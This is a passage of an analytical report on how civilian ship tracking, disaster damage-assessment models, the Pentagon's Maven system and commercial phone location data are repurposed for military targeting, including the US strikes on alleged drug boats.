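The US Navy co-hosts SeaVision, and both SeaVision and IORIS openly list armed forces among their users, so naval use of them is not mission creep. Skylight is a less clear case. Ai2 works with groups such as WildAid and the National Geographic Society, and Skylight's detections also appear as a layer on both of the other maps. A conservation group may think of Skylight as a tool against illegal fishing, while the same detections reach thousands of military and police users who look for other things. This is a possible route into targeting, but so far it has not been documented. None of the accounts of attacks on ships or boats discussed below names Skylight, SeaVision or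 IORIS as a source.

Militaries are increasingly involved in such maps. In 2022 Australia, India, Japan and the United States (the Quad) set up the Indo-Pacific Partnership for Maritime Domain Awareness (IPMDA) to give governments across the region a timely picture of their own waters from commercial satellite data. In 2026 a US Navy research centre hired the satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar, to supply the Indian navy and other partners. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific*, Vantor's software combines radar, optical images and AIS. It also records a vessel's distinguishing features as a "fingerprint" so that operators can recognise it later even if it never transmits. The results go directly into SeaVision and a separate Indian navy system.

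Will Cocos, who runs Vantor's US government business, said that dark vessels might be involved in illegal fishing, trafficking, sanctions evasion or military activity, a list that covers both police work and naval intelligence. A dark-vessel alert marks where a boat was, but the fingerprint also lets a user follow that boat from one sighting to the next, a step military planners call identifying. The partnership's members chose this openly, and the contract involves only surveillance.

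### When attackers use the safety signal

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, carried out more than 100 attacks on commercial shipping between late 2023 and October 2025. They hit or threatened vessels from over 60 countries and sank two bulk carriers in mid-2025. *New MARAD Advisory Urges Ships to Disable AIS Tracking in Red Sea* (Schuler, 2026) reports that MARAD responded on 26 March 2026 with the unusual advice that American ships in the southern Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and neighbouring waters consider switching AIS off, if they could do so without compromising safe navigation. According to the advisory, as quoted by Shipping Telegraph, ships with their transponders on were "at increased risk of being targeted by Houthis". The advisory was due to run until 22 September, according to MARAD's *Active Advisories*.

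Schuler calls this one of the clearest acknowledgements yet that adversaries use AIS to find and target merchant ships. It is an official judgement about a general pattern, and Schuler does not link any particular attack to a public tracking service. The Houthis also attacked ships whose AIS was off, but MARAD argues that turning it off makes a ship harder to track and to hit accurately.

Two details of the advisory support that judgement. The ships at highest risk included those whose owners had sent other ships to Israeli ports, and anyone can reconstruct past port calls from stored AIS records. MARAD also described callers who posed as Yemeni authorities and told crews to turn AIS on, a request attackers would have little reason to make if the signal were useless to them. Delaying the positions published on tracking websites would not stop a receiver on the Yemeni coast from picking up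 ships passing through the strait, which is 18 miles wide at its narrowest.

A ship that turns off AIS gives up the protection the system was invented to provide. Officers on other vessels no longer see its name, course and speed on their screens and have to find it by radar and by eye. If it goes missing, rescuers lack the trail of positions that would show where it was last afloat. MARAD asked crews to keep a sharper lookout and encouraged silent ships to send their positions regularly to American naval authorities. The navy then gets position data that nearby vessels, such as a fishing boat on a collision course, no longer receive.

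Authorities on shore lose information too. JMIC (2026), a multinational centre that advises merchant shipping on threats, based its regional traffic counts on AIS and cautioned in March 2026 that they might miss ships with their transponders off. Detection software now marks law-abiding container ships that follow MARAD's advice as dark vessels, the same label it gives smugglers.

The advice also cannot be uniform, because switching off AIS to avoid attack in one strait invites seizure in another. Earlier in 2026 American authorities told ships in the Strait of Hormuz to keep AIS on unless the US Navy instructed otherwise. gCaptain reports that Iran had used AIS silence to justify some of its seizures there.

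No organisation responsible for AIS ever approved its use for attacks. The case is therefore more like the civilian navigation chips found in Russian drones than the Danish police database, where an authority widened its own system. The effect on users is the same, though. Crews accepted AIS as a safety device and now have to consider the danger it poses.

### The Caribbean: from arrests to missiles

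In the Caribbean, the shift from civilian to military use came from inside the partnership that pooled intelligence on suspected drug boats at Joint Interagency Task Force South in Florida. As long as the Coast Guard handled those boats, their crews had the same rights as any criminal suspect.

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat and killed 11 people. Two of them had survived the first missile and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them, according to *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, by a Substack reporter who writes as theiceman. More strikes followed in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. On 30 November 2026 the military killed six people in the Caribbean in its first disclosed boat strike in more than a month. The news agency UPI counted it as the campaign's 73rd disclosed strike, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean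 strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The Associated Press counted at least 246 dead in the campaign, and UPI at least 249. A strike on 5 December killed two more people and brought the total to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

The White House says the strikes comply fully with the law of armed conflict. President Trump designated drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations, and his administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with them, which would make the people on the boats combatants. Bertrand reports that the Justice Department supported this reasoning in an opinion that remains classified. General Francis Donovan, who took over US Southern Command in February 2026, told the Senate Armed Services Committee the next month that he had read all the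 legal opinions but that the department decided whether to release them.

The military publishes little evidence about individual boats, and its announcements follow a formula. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strikes, Feb. 16, 2026* (2026) covers three boats and 11 deaths. Its key sentence begins "Intelligence confirmed", but the command did not describe the intelligence or name the dead. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm from military action, notes that the official video of a strike on 23 February shows a boat floating motionless.

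Bertrand's sources said that Britain considered the strikes illegal, did not want to be complicit in them, and had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States more than a month before mid-November 2025. The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks* places the halt in September.

British ministers have never confirmed a halt in intelligence sharing. In December 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that intelligence frameworks with the United States "continue" and that the foreign ministers of both countries had dismissed the reports. He also said twice that Britain "was not involved" in the strikes (Hansard, 2025). Lord Beamish, who chairs Parliament's intelligence committee, reminded him of a British rule against sharing intelligence that leads to extrajudicial killing. Hanson replied that Britain would meet its legal responsibilities.

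Part of Hanson's answer is consistent with a halt, since a general framework can continue while one kind of information is no longer shared, but his reference to the dismissals is not. Westminster Brief's *Caribbean US military action* records that an earlier speaker in the Lords said Britain had at times been selective in what it gave the task force. A quiet pause would therefore not have been new, but the evidence for this one still comes from unnamed officials.

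Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a London campaign group, used a freedom of information request to ask whether British personnel had served on American ships in the Caribbean between 1 September and 22 December 2025. The Ministry of Defence confirmed that Royal Navy personnel had, according to AOAV's *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes*. The ministry refused to give their number, their roles or the names of the ships. AOAV accepts that the answer does not show British involvement in any attack.

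President Gustavo Petro publicly announced in November 2025 that Colombia was suspending intelligence sharing with the United States until the strikes stopped, saying that the fight against drugs must respect the human rights of Caribbean people. It is unclear how long or how completely Colombia held to this. Four months later, Donovan told the senators that military ties with Colombia were still "very strong" and that an intelligence fusion cell was operating in Bogotá, though this does not show that Colombia had resumed sending the locations of boats. According to Just Security, the Netherlands also reportedly curtailed its intelligence cooperation, and Mexico arranged for its own navy to intercept boats near its coasts so that the Americans would not strike them there.

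Other governments moved closer to Washington, and by March 2026, 18 countries had joined the Americas Counter Cartel Coalition. Donovan said that governments in the region asked for help with domain awareness more than anything else. American officers also present surveillance as a benefit they can share with partners. Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello described Operation Southern Spear as a next step for the Navy's fleet of robotic vessels, and the Miami Herald reported that it would give partner nations access to shared intelligence and detection tools. The boat strikes are also called Operation Southern Spear. The task force that Southern Command set up in August 2026 to expand cooperation with partners carried out the strike of 30 November.

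A government that joins such a partnership to monitor its own waters may therefore be sharing data with the people who order the strikes. If it withdraws, as Britain reportedly did, it cannot take back the data it has already sent.

### Whether helping breaks the law

Just Security argues that states had a legal duty to stop helping with the strikes. The argument depends first on whether the strikes are lawful, since helping with a lawful operation is normally lawful too.

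Just Security argues that the United States is not in an armed conflict with drug smugglers, because an armed conflict with a group requires intense, protracted violence against an opponent with organised armed forces, and drug smuggling is not violence. In an armed conflict, the United States could attack members of the enemy's armed wing at any time, provided it followed rules such as taking precautions to protect civilians. Without one, human rights law governs the strikes and permits lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. The Coast Guard has continued to board boats without killing their crews and has seized more than 225,000 pounds of cocaine in the eastern Pacific since August 2025, as theiceman notes. This makes it hard to argue that missiles are a last resort.

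Just Security accepts that repeated American strikes might eventually make the violence intense enough to count as an armed conflict, but only if the other side also had organised forces. Washington also maintains that the main human rights treaty does not bind it outside its territory. Just Security responds that customary law, which applies everywhere, also bans arbitrary killing. UN experts have taken a similar view of the strikes. In September 2026 Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that they amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, according to Inquisitr.

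If the strikes are unlawful, the partner may share responsibility under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, which covers a state that helps another break the law. The help must contribute to the wrongful act, both states must be under the same obligation, and the helper must know the circumstances. Sending a boat's coordinates can meet the first condition, and the second is met because the ban on arbitrary killing binds every partner. On the third, Just Security wrote after 20 strikes that no state could still plead ignorance. Human rights law may require less and hold a state responsible for knowingly taking the risk, but this is unsettled. Just Security doubts that an American promise not to misuse the information would be enough.

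The argument is strongest for a position report on one suspected boat, sent to a task force whose government has announced that it will strike such boats. It is weaker for more general contributions. A state that feeds coastal radar into a map shared by 120 countries may not know who is looking at its data or why, so it would be harder to prove what the state knew. Pooling data can therefore make responsibility harder to assign, even though it makes the data more useful.

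### Whether AI helped to choose the boats

There is no public proof that AI helped choose any of the boats. The Pentagon has a system suited to the task, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines feeds from drones, satellites and radar on one display, detects objects automatically, and suggests weapons for targets its operator has picked. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

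Southern Command has used Maven for years. Theiceman cites a Palantir product sheet that lists the command among Maven's users. It also cites Cameron Stanley, the command's former technology adviser, who said the command had once used Maven to identify a drug-running vessel, which a crew then boarded. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages the system, said Maven had helped intercept more than three dozen suspect vessels. These statements describe the use of AI to find and identify vessels for law enforcement at sea.

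The evidence on AI's role in the strikes themselves is mixed. Southern Command refused to tell theiceman which tools it uses in targeting. A source familiar with the operations said that Special Operations Command, which had a leading role in the early strikes, insisted it had not used Maven. In March 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Donovan to promise not to use AI in decisions to use lethal force. Donovan said that "only humans" were involved in the previous night's targeting process and that "the data was helping us make decisions". His answer leaves open whether software had sorted the data before people looked at it.

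Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for whistleblowers, thinks Maven was probably used, because finding small, fast boats across a wide sea is exactly what it was made for and because the strikes came so quickly. Her reasons make the use of AI plausible, but the command also has drones, informants and intercepted communications, and people could have found these boats without a model.

### What a false alarm costs

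The risk of error does not depend on whether a person or a model does the searching. It comes from looking for something rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10,000 boats are at sea and 50 of them are smuggling drugs. A detector finds 90% of the smugglers and wrongly flags 5% of the other boats:

- smugglers flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- other boats flagged: 0.05 × 9,950 = 497.5
- boats flagged in all: about 543
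- share of flagged boats that are smugglers: 45 ÷ 542.5 ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flagged boats are innocent, even though the detector sounds accurate. In general, if b is the share of smugglers among all boats, d the share of smugglers that the detector finds, and f the share of other boats that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Because only 0.5% of the boats are smugglers, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. For half of the flagged boats to be smugglers, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

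A second check can help. If an analyst with the same error rates as the detector reviewed the 543 boats independently, about 40 smugglers and 25 others would remain, and the share of smugglers would rise to roughly 62%. The improvement will probably be smaller if the analyst and the detector rely on the same sign, such as a fast boat without AIS, because the analyst will then tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

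A coast guard can work with a detector even if only 8% of the boats it flags carry drugs. Its crews board 543 boats, find drugs on 45 and let the others go after a delay. Each boarding also shows whether the boat was carrying drugs, so the coast guard can measure how often the detector is wrong and improve it.

A missile strike kills the crew and usually destroys the evidence, so a mistaken identification can't be corrected. If a command counted every boat it sank as a smuggler, its records would show no errors, however poor its detector was. The real error rate of the American strikes is unknown, and the invented figures are not an estimate of it. Southern Command told theiceman that joint reviews vet its targets and that everyone killed was an "affiliated member" of a designated organisation, but it has released no names that would let anyone check this.

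Other ways of discovering mistakes are weak. At the March hearing Senator Mazie Hirono cited reports that the command had no working channel for reporting civilian casualties and had cut its staff for limiting civilian harm from four people to one contractor. Donovan replied that he was paying for one separate position from his own budget and had moved the others into the cell that plans strikes. Staff who look for errors would then work in the same cell as the planners who might have made them.

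Inquisitr reports that Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike have sued the Trump administration. They say a drone attack destroyed their boat and badly burned two of them, and that American officers then tied them up and had them locked in a Salvadoran prison for two weeks. The families of two Trinidadians killed in another strike have also sued, saying the two were on their way home from farm work in Venezuela.

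## Disaster-relief models and their use in war

Ship tracking can help a military find and identify a target. Damage mapping could help it assess what an attack did, which is the last step of targeting. Engineers developed damage-mapping models to quickly show relief agencies which buildings are still standing in the days after earthquakes, floods and wildfires.

*Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery* (Gapp, Henry and colleagues) cites an estimate that one person can grade the damage to at most 100 buildings an hour from satellite images. The 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria damaged or destroyed about 160,000 buildings, so grading them all would have taken one analyst at least 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

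### How software grades damage

The software needs two satellite images of the same place, one from before the disaster and one from after. Engineers align them so that each pixel covers the same ground in both. A neural network then outlines the buildings, compares the two images inside each outline and grades the damage to each building.

Developers commonly train these networks on xBD, a public dataset of satellite images that Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper *xBD*. Annotators outlined the buildings on the image taken before the disaster, because a disaster can change a building's shape beyond recognition. They then laid the outlines over the later image and graded the damage to each building. Experts from NASA, the California Air National Guard and FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, checked a random sample and found that 2–3% of the grades were wrong.

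Disaster agencies had no common scale. Ritwik Gupta, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, told AFCEA's *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence* that FEMA's scale mainly suited hurricanes and earthquakes, while California's fire service used a quite different one. The agencies settled on four grades:

| Grade | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No trace of water, fire or structural harm |
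| 1, minor damage | Some burning, missing roof parts, visible cracks, or water around the building |
| 2, major damage | Part of a wall or roof has collapsed, or water or mud surrounds the building |
| 3, destroyed | The building has burned, collapsed or disappeared, or water or mud covers at least part of it |

The dataset covers 19 disasters and 45,362 square kilometres. It probably contains 425,368 different buildings, exactly half the 850,736 usually reported. The smaller figure is the sum of the counts for the four grades and the buildings that annotators could not classify. The larger figure seems to count each building twice, once in the earlier image and once in the later one.

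The grades partly describe a building's surroundings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) notes that in floods, water around an intact house is enough for it to be labelled as damaged. A model trained on such labels may learn to detect water and mud near a building instead of broken walls. It could then misjudge damage in a war, where a shell or missile can wreck one building and leave the next untouched. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a review of the field, describes a dataset for testing this weakness, made by cutting single damaged buildings out of xBD's tsunami images and blending them into undamaged scenes.

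### A relief contest run by the Pentagon

xBD was a military project with a civilian purpose from the start. The US Defense Department funded it, and two of its creators worked at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Their paper presents the data as a resource for research on humanitarian aid and disaster recovery.

In 2019 the unit used xBD to run xView2, a prize contest for software that finds buildings and grades their damage. It drew 2,000 submissions from 20 countries and ended in January 2020. The organisers published the five winning programs as open source and built a prototype from two of them, the most accurate and the fastest. In 2020 officials used the prototype to make preliminary assessments of damage from several California wildfires and hurricanes Laura, Delta and Zeta.

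Gupta told AFCEA that the contest was meant to get working uses of AI into the Defense Department, and that helping first responders was the best way to do it. Relief was thus both a goal and a way to introduce the technology to the military. All the military uses he described were responses to disasters.

### Testing disaster models on Mariupol

*Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on natural disasters could grade war damage. The researchers came from the Polytechnic University of Turin, an Italian software company and the Italian Red Cross, and the European Space Agency funded the work under a programme for humanitarian crises.

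Researchers bought two satellite images of Mariupol, taken in July 2021 and August 2022, before and after Russian forces besieged the Ukrainian city. They graded the damage to 6,310 buildings in the worst-hit 16 square kilometres, taking 2,405 grades from United Nations damage maps and having civil engineers assign the rest. Then they downloaded four networks from the winning xView2 entry and ran them on the images, first unchanged and then after retraining. For the retraining, they divided the city into quarters, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on every quarter.

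Simple accuracy is a poor way to score such models. About three quarters of the buildings in xBD are undamaged, so a program that marked every building "no damage" would be about 75% accurate but useless. Researchers therefore calculate the F1 score, the F-score used in the tents example, separately for each damage grade. That program would score zero for every grade except "no damage". If 100 buildings are destroyed and a model marks 80 as destroyed, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 for that grade is 0.67.

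Risso and colleagues merged the two worst damage grades, leaving three, and averaged the scores. Without retraining, the four networks scored between 38% and 47%, compared with the researchers' estimate of about 33% for random guessing. They scored only 31% to 42% on moderate damage. The network that performed best after retraining rose from 38% to 59% overall and from 31% to 72% on moderate damage. A second network rose from 39% to 55%, but the other two each fell by one percentage point. When the networks only had to classify buildings as damaged or undamaged, the best score was 69%.

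Trained from scratch on Mariupol alone, the best network reached 56%, only three points below the version first trained on xBD. With thousands of local labels available, the disaster data added little. The main things that transferred were the network's design and the published code, which anyone could download.

### Half an hour of labelling

Because labels are the main expense, Gapp and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested how few a model needs. They graded 5,075 buildings in six Ukrainian areas and started from ChangeMamba, a public model design, which they trained on xBD and artificial disaster images. They presented their results at a conference in Toronto in July 2026.

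To adapt the model they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a network's large tables of weights. LoRA leaves the original table W₀ alone and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables, A and B:

W = W₀ + s × A × B

Here s sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If A is 1,000 by 4 and B is 4 by 1,000, they hold 8,000 numbers in total, so training adjusts less than 1% as many. The number 4 is called the rank. A low rank restricts the correction to a few simple patterns, which also makes it harder for the model to memorise a small set of examples.

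In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on five areas and tested it on the sixth, which was not in its training data. The table gives F1 scores, which can range from 0 to 1.

| Test area | Buildings | All grades, before | All grades, after | "Destroyed", before | "Destroyed", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut | 797 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Hostomel-Irpin | 634 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
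| Lysychansk | 574 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Mariupol | 1,116 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Rubizhne | 1,205 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Sievierodonetsk | 749 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The same model scored about 0.76 on disaster images it had not trained on. Fine-tuning raised scores by up to 40 percentage points (reported in the paper as "by up to 40%"), with the largest rise in Sievierodonetsk, from 0.17 to 0.57. The score for Hostomel-Irpin hardly improved, which Gapp and colleagues attribute to a cluster of small, tightly packed industrial buildings with metal roofs, unlike anything in the training images.

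These scores look worse than Risso's partly because of how the researchers combined the grades. They took the harmonic mean, which a single weak grade pulls down sharply. For Hostomel-Irpin after fine-tuning, the four grades scored 0.68, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.12:

4 ÷ (1/0.68 + 1/0.29 + 1/0.28 + 1/0.12) ≈ 0.24

An ordinary average of the same scores would be 0.34.

The other experiment imitated an emergency by giving the model only 12 labelled buildings of each grade from the city it was about to assess. Labelling these 48 buildings takes about half an hour, and training took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Four cities had enough suitable buildings for the test. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.49 in Mariupol, from 0.29 to 0.48 in Sievierodonetsk and from 0.21 to 0.39 in Bakhmut, but only from 0.42 to 0.49 in Rubizhne. Doubling the labels added at most another 0.08.

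The half hour does not include the long initial training, which a developer needs to do only once. It also excludes the work of preparing the images. The team needed high-resolution images from before and after the fighting, and the cities had changed so much that it sometimes had to match points in the two images by hand before the software could align them. Every run started from the disaster-trained model, so the experiment does not show how well training on 48 buildings would have worked without it. Pre-training probably matters more here than it did for Risso and colleagues, who had thousands of labels.

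Both teams did this work to speed up disaster relief, and neither reports an armed force using its model. Their results show how little effort it would take to put the models to military use.

### What a damage map can tell a commander

The same pair of images and the same four damage grades can help rescuers find collapsed buildings, so that they can send crews and supplies there, and help a commander who has ordered a strike judge whether the building has collapsed or should be attacked again.

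As with the tents, relief agencies can tolerate many mistakes about individual buildings if the map shows the worst-hit districts. In Hostomel-Irpin, the adapted model found the areas of heavy damage even though it often confused major damage with destruction. A strike assessment usually concerns one particular building, and the models are still weak at that level. After fine-tuning, the score for "destroyed" ranged from 0.12 to 0.56, and in Rubizhne it fell from 0.76 to 0.43 while the overall score improved. If a model marks a ruined building as standing, a relief agency might send help late, and a commander might order another strike on a site where rescuers are already working.

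Satellite images also mostly show roofs. Gupta and colleagues warn that their damage scale can't match the precision of an inspection on the ground. A factory may keep working under a damaged roof or stand idle under an intact one, and commanders care as much about what it can still do as about its physical damage.

Assessing damage is also different from choosing a target. A damage model outlines every building it detects, whether school or barracks, and its output doesn't show who is inside or whether the building is a military objective. Someone has to determine that from other information before the first attack. Damage assessment still influences later attacks, because a commander who learns that a target survived may strike it again.

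The US military has shown interest in this use. In 2022 an unnamed inquirer asked the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a research service that the Pentagon sponsors, what work existed on detecting battle damage in satellite images with machine learning. The inquirer wanted to develop tools that automatically assess physical damage to buildings. Knight (2022) answered in *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, a survey that included xView2 and other disaster research because some of the techniques might also apply to battle damage. She also wrote that an automatic classifier with few false alarms would be valuable to the Pentagon for several purposes.

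Her main example of work on war damage was a 2021 study by researchers in Spain, who trained a network to spot rubble and bomb craters in Syrian cities. Given one destroyed site and one intact site at random, their model gave the destroyed one the higher score more than nine times in ten. But its average precision was only a little over 0.42, because destroyed buildings were rare in the sample.

Knight's report shows that someone wanted the tool and that a Pentagon service, which spends no more than four hours researching such an inquiry, pointed to disaster models as a source of techniques. It does not show that anyone built the tool.

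### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in June 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces, also started with disaster relief, in a project on floods and wildfires. A team went to work during Hurricane Florence that September and built a prototype to help find people and inspect infrastructure. "Our goal is to save lives," Brendan McCord, the centre's chief architect, said in FedScoop's *Leadership offers a few clues*.

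In 2019 the centre worked with FEMA, the federal weather and ocean agency NOAA, the Civil Air Patrol and the University of Hawaii's Pacific Disaster Center on software that mapped flood water, graded damage to buildings and found blocked roads. The Indiana National Guard tested a prototype that autumn.

The centre's emphasis soon changed. In August 2019 its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told reporters that its biggest project for the 2020 budget year would be "AI for maneuver and fires" (JAIC, *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives*). He said it might include target development and shortening the time between detecting something and shooting at it. In May 2020 the centre gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $806 million for this work, by then called joint warfighting. That August, Rivers (2020) reported in *JAIC to Launch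 ‘Joint Warfighting’ AI Lethality Effort; Dana Deasy Comments* that the Pentagon's chief information officer had called it the centre's "first lethality project". By November joint warfighting was the centre's flagship, and its annual budget had grown from $89 million to $268 million in a year.

The centre had a military purpose from the beginning, although from outside it looks like a case of mission creep, in which a relief project became a weapons project in two years. Its founding memo referred to AI that would "expand Joint Force advantages", according to Inside Government Contracts (2018). Military Times (2018) reported in the same week that the centre would take over Project Maven, which analysed drone video.

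The centre's officials openly said they left warfighting until later because it was the hardest problem. Nand Mulchandani, the chief technology officer, described disaster relief and the prediction of helicopter repairs as "starter AI projects" whose algorithms "were not that hard", in Tadjdeh (2020), *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out*. FedScoop's *Military’s AI hub is ready to think about war* called the early projects "lower-risk and more public-friendly", which suggests another advantage of starting with them. The centre opened in the year that Google's staff protested against Maven, and rescuing flood victims was easier to defend in public than analysing drone video. None of the officials gave this as their reason.

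Judged by the five questions from the opening section, JAIC looks like a military body that started with easy work. Its stated purpose included war, and the Pentagon decided on the change and announced it in advance. The civilian partners had some notice. JAIC's *DoD AI in Disaster Response Demonstrates Progress, Promise for Future* (2019) said that lessons from relief work would inform the centre's other projects. It did not specify whether this meant management experience or the software itself, and no public evidence shows that the flood tool or its data went into the warfighting project.

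Shanahan said in 2020 that NATO members were interested in lower-risk uses, such as disaster relief, and that some suspected the American effort focused too much on lethal weapons. Such a government could share flood models with the Pentagon without joining its weapons work, as long as the two stayed separate.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a military project from the start. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to sort drone video with AI because its analysts could not watch all the footage. Google supplied technology for it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the work, and the company withdrew from the project.

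Those employees faced a question similar to the one facing people who contribute data to a shared system. They had joined a company with civilian products and found that their work was being used to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew from Maven, but the project continued with other suppliers. It is unclear from the sources whether the withdrawal delayed it. By November 2020, according to Mulchandani, his centre again had contracts with Google, in health and other fields, and with all the other large technology companies.

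By October 2022 the Pentagon was dividing Project Maven among several of its offices (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the project, to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A tool for sorting video had become a platform for planning operations, including attacks. Palantir has since added commercial language models to it.

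The war with Iran in 2026 accelerated the growth of the Maven Smart System. About 50,000 people used it in January and more than 100,000 in September, a Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure does not show how many of the targets the software suggested or how many were mistakes.

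In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget by the end of September. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The system's uses outside combat are also growing and now include logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Cameron Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

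### Maven in a hurricane

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded western North Carolina and cut off many communities. The affected states asked for military help, and the armed forces used the Maven Smart System in a hurricane response for the first time, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*. The software combined road closures, the state of communications, troop movements and FEMA's surveys on one map. Staff had previously typed such information into separate spreadsheets. Officials used the map to find areas that had received no help and to redirect food, water and medicine.

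Colonel Sean Shields, who commanded an engineer brigade in the relief effort, discussed it in a U.S. Army War College podcast (2026). The effort was the first time anyone had run Maven on an unclassified network, which let civilian agencies share the military's map. The officials who briefed reporters said they relied on public data as far as possible and avoided anything specific to the battlefield.

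The Army's way of choosing targets went into relief work as well. CALL, the Center for Army Lessons Learned, published an account in April 2025 of how the North Carolina National Guard formed an eight-person cell to organise information about the damage. Three of its members were artillery specialists in targeting. They applied the Army's standard cycle for attacks, which has four steps:

1. **Decide:** they listed the communities that most needed help, much as planners list the most valuable targets.
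2. **Detect:** they confirmed each community's location and needs from public information, ground patrols and aircraft.
3. **Deliver:** they passed the information to the units that had supplies to send.
4. **Assess:** they checked whether the help had worked and began again.

The cell used Excel and ordinary mapping software, so its success did not depend on Maven. The cycle transfers from disaster relief to war because each step directs scarce resources, whether drinking water or missiles, to the right place. It omits the check on whether a place may lawfully be attacked, which delivering water does not require.

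### What relief work gave back to the military

The hurricane relief work gave the military practice with Maven. An official told DefenseScoop that repeated use in unfamiliar conditions would "naturally enable us to be more effective no matter where we go". Officials declined to answer when reporters asked how the work might help to tune Maven for the battlefield, so it isn't clear whether the armed forces changed the software because of what they learned in North Carolina.

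It also gave them data links between the military, the National Guard and civilian agencies, which the officials wanted to keep after the storm so that nobody would have to rebuild them for the next one. Keeping them makes sense for disaster relief, since the North Carolina cell started work four days after the hurricane and then needed about a week to produce useful assessments. But a permanent link from a civilian agency to a platform that also supports strikes could later carry data for other purposes. No source reports that this has happened with the Helene data.

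The civilian agencies agreed to share data for relief, so it would be mission creep if the military used the links for something else without asking them.

In November 2026 the Coast Guard's modernisation plan included Maven, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, also uses Maven. If both organisations work on the same platform, its access permissions will determine whether the people who plan the strikes can also see a position that the Coast Guard recorded for a rescue or an arrest.

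## Personal data and surveillance tools in targeting

Records about people can change purpose in the same way as records about ships and buildings. A company, an aid agency or a government collects them to provide a service. Someone else then buys, copies or seizes them and links them to other records about the same person. This usually requires an identifier that appears in both sets, such as a phone number, a fingerprint or the number advertisers use to recognise a phone. An armed force can use the resulting profile or location to find and identify that person.

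### From a storm app to a map of someone's life

In *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, Cox (2020) traced data from several phone apps to X-Mode, an American data broker with military contractors among its customers. The apps included Global Storms, which follows hurricanes, and Muslim Pro, which reminds people when to pray, shows the direction of Mecca, and had more than 98 million downloads.

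X-Mode gave developers code to put in their apps and paid them by the number of users. An app with 50,000 daily users in the United States earned $1,500 a month. Cox's colleagues at the technology site Motherboard monitored the traffic from Muslim Pro and saw the app send X-Mode the phone's position, the time, the phone's model and the name of its Wi-Fi network. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the data X-Mode sold also included the phone's advertising ID, a number that Apple's and Google's operating systems give every phone so that advertisers can recognise it from one app to the next.

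Brokers also get data from advertising auctions. When an app has space for an advert, an exchange sends a description of the phone, often including its location, to many possible advertisers at once, and even those who lose the auction receive it.

The advertising ID lets a broker join records that came from different apps. The table follows an invented phone, A71.

| Step | What the holder of the data now knows |
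|---|---|
| A storm app asks for a position | A71 was at this point at 21:04 |
| A broker adds rows with the same ID from other apps | Where A71 has been for three months |
| Software looks for places where the phone stays | A71 spends its nights at one house and its weekdays at one garage |
| An analyst looks up the house in an address list | A71 probably belongs to a certain mechanic |
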